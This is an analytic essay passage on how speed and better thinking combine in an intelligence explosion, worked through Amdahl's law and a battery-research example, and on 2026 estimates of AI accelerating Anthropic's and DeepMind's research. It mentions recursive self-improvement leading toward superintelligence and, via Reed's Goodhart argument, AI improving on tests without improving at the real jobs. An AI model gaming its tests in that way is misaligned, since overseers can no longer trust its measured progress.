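An intelligence explosion and a speed explosion could each happen without the other, but Chalmers writes that they "work particularly well together". He imagines machines that take two years of their own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. After ten generations, speed has risen 1,024-fold and intelligence 2.6-fold, in just under four years. Without the gain in speed, the same ten generations would take 20 years. The example assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Chalmers makes this assumption for simplicity and acknowledges that others might reject it.

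He also accepts that the laws of physics would stop the process before anything became infinite. Manufacturing would slow it much earlier, because each new processor has to be built as well as designed. Suppose manufacturing adds a fixed three months to each generation. Ten generations then take about six and a half years instead of four, and speed never becomes infinite. It eventually doubles about every three months, which is still very fast, but nearly all of that time goes to manufacturing, so faster designers make little difference.

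### When speed changes what a mind can do

Chalmers defines speed and intelligence as separate, but in practice more speed can let a mind think in a different way. Bostrom estimates that a brain can perform only about a hundred sequential steps per second, so it cannot run a long serial calculation quickly. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, he adds that many of the most useful algorithms are hard to split into parallel parts. He thinks the brain would do many mental tasks far better if it could combine its pattern recognition with fast sequential processing.

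Suppose working out the best way to avoid a collision takes 10,000 steps. A driver who thinks at 100 steps a second would need 100 seconds, so with only one second to react, they have to rely on habit. A mind a thousand times as fast would finish in a tenth of a second, and to a passenger it would seem to have an instinct that people lack.

Fast calculations can also become parts of larger ones. A person who needs 100 seconds to evaluate one option would need 83 minutes to compare 50, so they would probably use a rule of thumb instead. The faster mind could compare all 50 in five seconds every time it faced a similar choice.

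These differences depend on a deadline or a person's patience. With enough time and paper, the driver could do the same calculation after the trip. Speed therefore makes a thought available in more situations without putting it beyond human understanding.

On some problems, more speed is also a poor substitute for a better method. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem with n variables, a mind ten times as fast can handle only about three more variables in the same time. A method that takes n² steps would let the original mind solve much larger problems without thinking any faster.

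### A project that takes 100 days

Imagine a research team that needs 100 days to find and fix a fault in a new battery. Its members spend 60 days thinking, 25 explaining things to each other and 15 waiting for experiments, and do these things one after another. The table shows how long the project would take with different improvements.

| Team | Thinking | Communicating | Waiting | Total days | Times as fast |
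|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 | 1 |
| Ten times the speed | 6 | 2.5 | 15 | 23.5 | 4.3 |
| Better thought | 30 | 5 | 15 | 50 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 0.5 | 15 | 18.5 | 5.4 |
| Better thought, with fewer experiments | 30 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Ten times the speed, better thought and fewer experiments | 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 8.5 | 11.8 |

Tenfold speed shortens the time the team spends thinking and communicating, but testing the batteries takes as long as before. In this example, better thought halves the thinking time because the team finds a shorter route to the answer, and it cuts the communicating time to a fifth because the team shares ideas without putting everything into words.

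The team with both gains is 5.4 times as fast as the original, rather than the 8.5 times it would be if the gains multiplied. Better thought saves the original team 50 days but the faster team only five, because the faster team already spent little time thinking and communicating.

The result changes if better thought also reduces the number of experiments. Suppose the fault has 16 possible causes and each test takes a day. Ruling out one cause at a time could take 15 days, but a team that saw how to rule out half the remaining causes with each test would need only four. The table allows five days for testing. Better thought alone now makes the team 2.5 times as fast, and adding tenfold speed makes it 11.8 times as fast, which is more than the product of the separate gains, 10.6. This is because better thought removes ten days of waiting, a small part of the original project but more than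 half of the 18.5 days that a team with both advantages would otherwise need.

### The rule behind the example

Amdahl's law, which Sotala applied to extra processors, also covers a faster mind. If speed can shorten a fraction f of a project, and the mind does that part s times as fast, the whole project goes

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Here f is 0.85 and s is 10, which gives 4.3. Even infinite speed would give only 1/0.15, or 6.7, because the 15 days of waiting would remain. Better thought that leaves the waiting alone cannot raise that ceiling. Cutting the waiting to five days raises it to 20.

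The same reasoning shows when gains multiply. Let A be the days that speed can shorten and W the days of waiting. Better thought reduces A to a fraction a of its former length and W to a fraction w. The three gains are then

speed alone: (A + W)/(A/s + W)

better thought alone: (A + W)/(aA + wW)

both: (A + W)/(aA/s + wW).

The combined gain is larger than the product of the separate gains when

AW(a − w)(1 − 1/s) > 0.

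If a project involves some waiting and thought gets faster, the combined gain exceeds the product of the separate gains when w is smaller than a. This means better thought has to cut the waiting by a larger proportion than it cuts everything else. In the battery project, a is 35/85, or 0.41. If the waiting doesn't change, w is 1 and the combined gain falls short of the product. If the waiting drops from 15 days to five, w is 0.33 and the combined gain exceeds the product. If w equals a, the gains multiply exactly.

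The gains from richer thought and faster thought also multiply exactly if there is no waiting. Sotala's production-planning example was pure calculation, so the gains from hardware and algorithms multiplied.

Real teams can think while an experiment runs, which makes experiments even more of a bottleneck. If the battery team could overlap its experiments perfectly with its 85 days of thinking and communicating, the original project would take 85 days. At ten times the speed, the thinking and communicating would take 8.5 days, but the experiments would still take 15, so the project would take 15 days. Better thinking would then shorten the project only if it reduced the time needed for experiments.

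Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, makes a similar point about programming in a 2026 analysis of Anthropic's researchers. If their other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise their output only up to a ceiling. A reader calculates that this ceiling would be twice their original output if half their time originally went on other work. Another contributor to the discussion describes testing product ideas more quickly and cheaply but finding good ones about as often as before, which suggests a gain in speed without better judgment.

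The discussion so far measures better thought only by the days it saves. If the original team would never have found the fault, the gain can't be expressed as a ratio of times.

### Mechanisms that save time and mechanisms that cost it

Exchanging internal states can be faster than writing text, as in Cache-to-Cache, but it saves less time if the model sharing its state must first write a draft, as in Draft-KV.

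Loops usually slow a model down. The parallel design that Yang and colleagues adopted from earlier work avoids most of the slowdown. It also saves memory, because later passes reuse the first pass's cache and need their own keys and values only for the nearest 64 tokens. Even an ordinary loop might not delay the answer if it let the model write fewer tokens. A model that took twice as long over each token but needed half as many would finish at the same time.

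Feeding hidden states back into a model adds little overhead while it is answering, but makes training slower and harder to run in parallel. In Chalmers's story, each successor would therefore take longer to build.

A slow method can still be worthwhile for a fast mind. Suppose the better way of thinking takes twice as long per step. The battery team then still needs 60 days of thinking at ordinary speed, but it needs only five days of experiments and shares ideas as efficiently as before. At ten times the speed, it would finish in 11.5 days, compared with 23.5 for a team that had only the extra speed. Nearly all the difference comes from choosing better experiments.

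### Waiting for the real world

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that for most skills the waiting cannot be avoided. He says nobody becomes good at a task without practising it, and practice usually requires slow contact with the real world, one attempt after another. Programming is an exception because the code in a model's training text is the finished work, while for most jobs the text contains only descriptions and advice. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes. (Github is a website where programmers share code, and a Series B is a stage of raising money for a company.) He compares the usual way of training language models to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

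Better algorithms could learn more from less data, but Reed argues that this will not help if the relevant data does not exist.

He also doubts that simulations could supply it. Researchers cannot tell whether a simulation teaches the right skill without comparing it to the real task. Even in programming, he reports, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. Other information does not exist until people act. For example, no simulation can show what customers will want before they have had a chance to choose. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. He expects an isolated AI to get better at its tests without getting much better at the jobs they represent.

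Reed calls his own claims "bombastic" and partly a guess, and his objection is weakest for systems like AlphaZero, which could do without human games because the rules of chess define the whole problem and a computer can play as many games as needed. Mathematics is similar when a program can check each proof. AI research lies in between, since a company can try a new training method inside its own data centre, but the tests it uses to judge the result may mislead it. Reed's objection is strongest for work that depends on how people, markets or living things respond.

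This objection is weaker for digital minds, because copies can gather experience in many places at once and then pool it, although current methods of merging weights lose much of what the copies learned. A thousand copies that each worked for one day would collect nearly three years of experience. Reed himself expects progress to come from putting AI to work throughout the economy, and a mind that can be copied could enter thousands of workplaces far sooner than a person could.

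Copies do not help when each lesson depends on the one before. Reed finds that his careful plans for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours to play, usually collapse within minutes. A thousand copies could play a thousand games in 12 hours, but playing ten games in a row, each using the lessons of the last, would take anyone five days of play against opponents who moved at human speed.

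The same limit applies to the battery team. If its 15 days of waiting were 15 separate one-day tests, 15 laboratories could run them all in one day, and the fast team with better thought would finish the project in 4.5 days. If the team had to watch one battery for 15 days, extra laboratories would save no time.

### How much AI has sped up Anthropic's research

Measurements of AI research now provide some evidence about real bottlenecks. The most detailed are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

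METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It based this estimate partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

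Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. That might mean Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than its scores suggested, or that its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models are. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025.

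Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much faster researchers would have to improve their methods to double the rate of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If each had contributed half of past progress and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

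Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and computers on which to run experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally:

progress in methods ∝ work^½ × experiment computing^½.

Researchers would have to get four to nine times as much done to make methods improve two to three times as fast without extra computers. She raises her estimate to about ten because later improvements are harder to find than earlier ones. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

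She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than to each researcher gaining nine colleagues, since a team of ten rarely does ten times as much as one person. Her comparison expresses the size of the effect as a gain in speed, but some of the effect could equally come from better ideas or from running many agents at once.

Unlike Amdahl's law, Cotra's formula sets no fixed limit on the speedup, because it assumes that researchers can always make up for scarce experiments with more thought, though with diminishing returns. Under this formula, a hundredfold increase in work would speed up progress in methods tenfold, whereas the battery team could never exceed a 6.7-fold speedup without reducing its experiments. Which formula is right depends on how well thought can replace experiments, and a mind with unusually good judgment about what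 to test might replace more of them.

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gave AI too much credit for that acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has good reason to buy more computers for their experiments. He uses a similar formula from Greenblatt, with an exponent of 0.55 for work and 0.45 for computing. Under this formula, doubling the pace of progress takes 3.5 times as much work if computing stays the same, but only twice as much if computing also doubles. After accounting for the growth in computing, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent.

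This dispute raises the same issue as the battery example. Extra computers shorten the wait for experiments, which makes faster researchers more valuable, and those researchers make the computers worth buying. Part of the acceleration comes only from combining the two.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, AI research is not yet close to a ceiling like the battery team's. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, to avoid helping competitors. He also notes that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and that someone looking only at publicly released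 models could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed apart from one sudden jump.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration causes further acceleration, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is a modern version of Chalmers's combined explosion. Its first step is based on measurements, and the rest on the assumption that later steps will follow the same pattern.

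### Google DeepMind's two accounts

By contrast, in October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for the model of that name, found no significant acceleration in Google DeepMind's progress. But in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing abilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that he meant AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug later systems.

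Both accounts may be true. The effect could have grown between October and November, or the laboratory could have needed AI's help just to keep up its old pace. Cotra's calculation shows how the second might happen. Each improvement takes more work than the one before, so progress could stay steady even if AI were contributing a lot.

These measurements combine the effects of faster work, more copies, better ideas and more computing power, so none of them isolates a qualitative advantage. They also don't separate agents that write to each other from agents that share internal states. To test whether richer and faster thought multiply each other, a laboratory could give the same project to four teams built from one model. Two teams would communicate in text and two by sharing internal states, and within each pair one team would run ten times as fast as the other. The project would need to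 include experiments that take time to run, and the teams would need to choose those experiments themselves.
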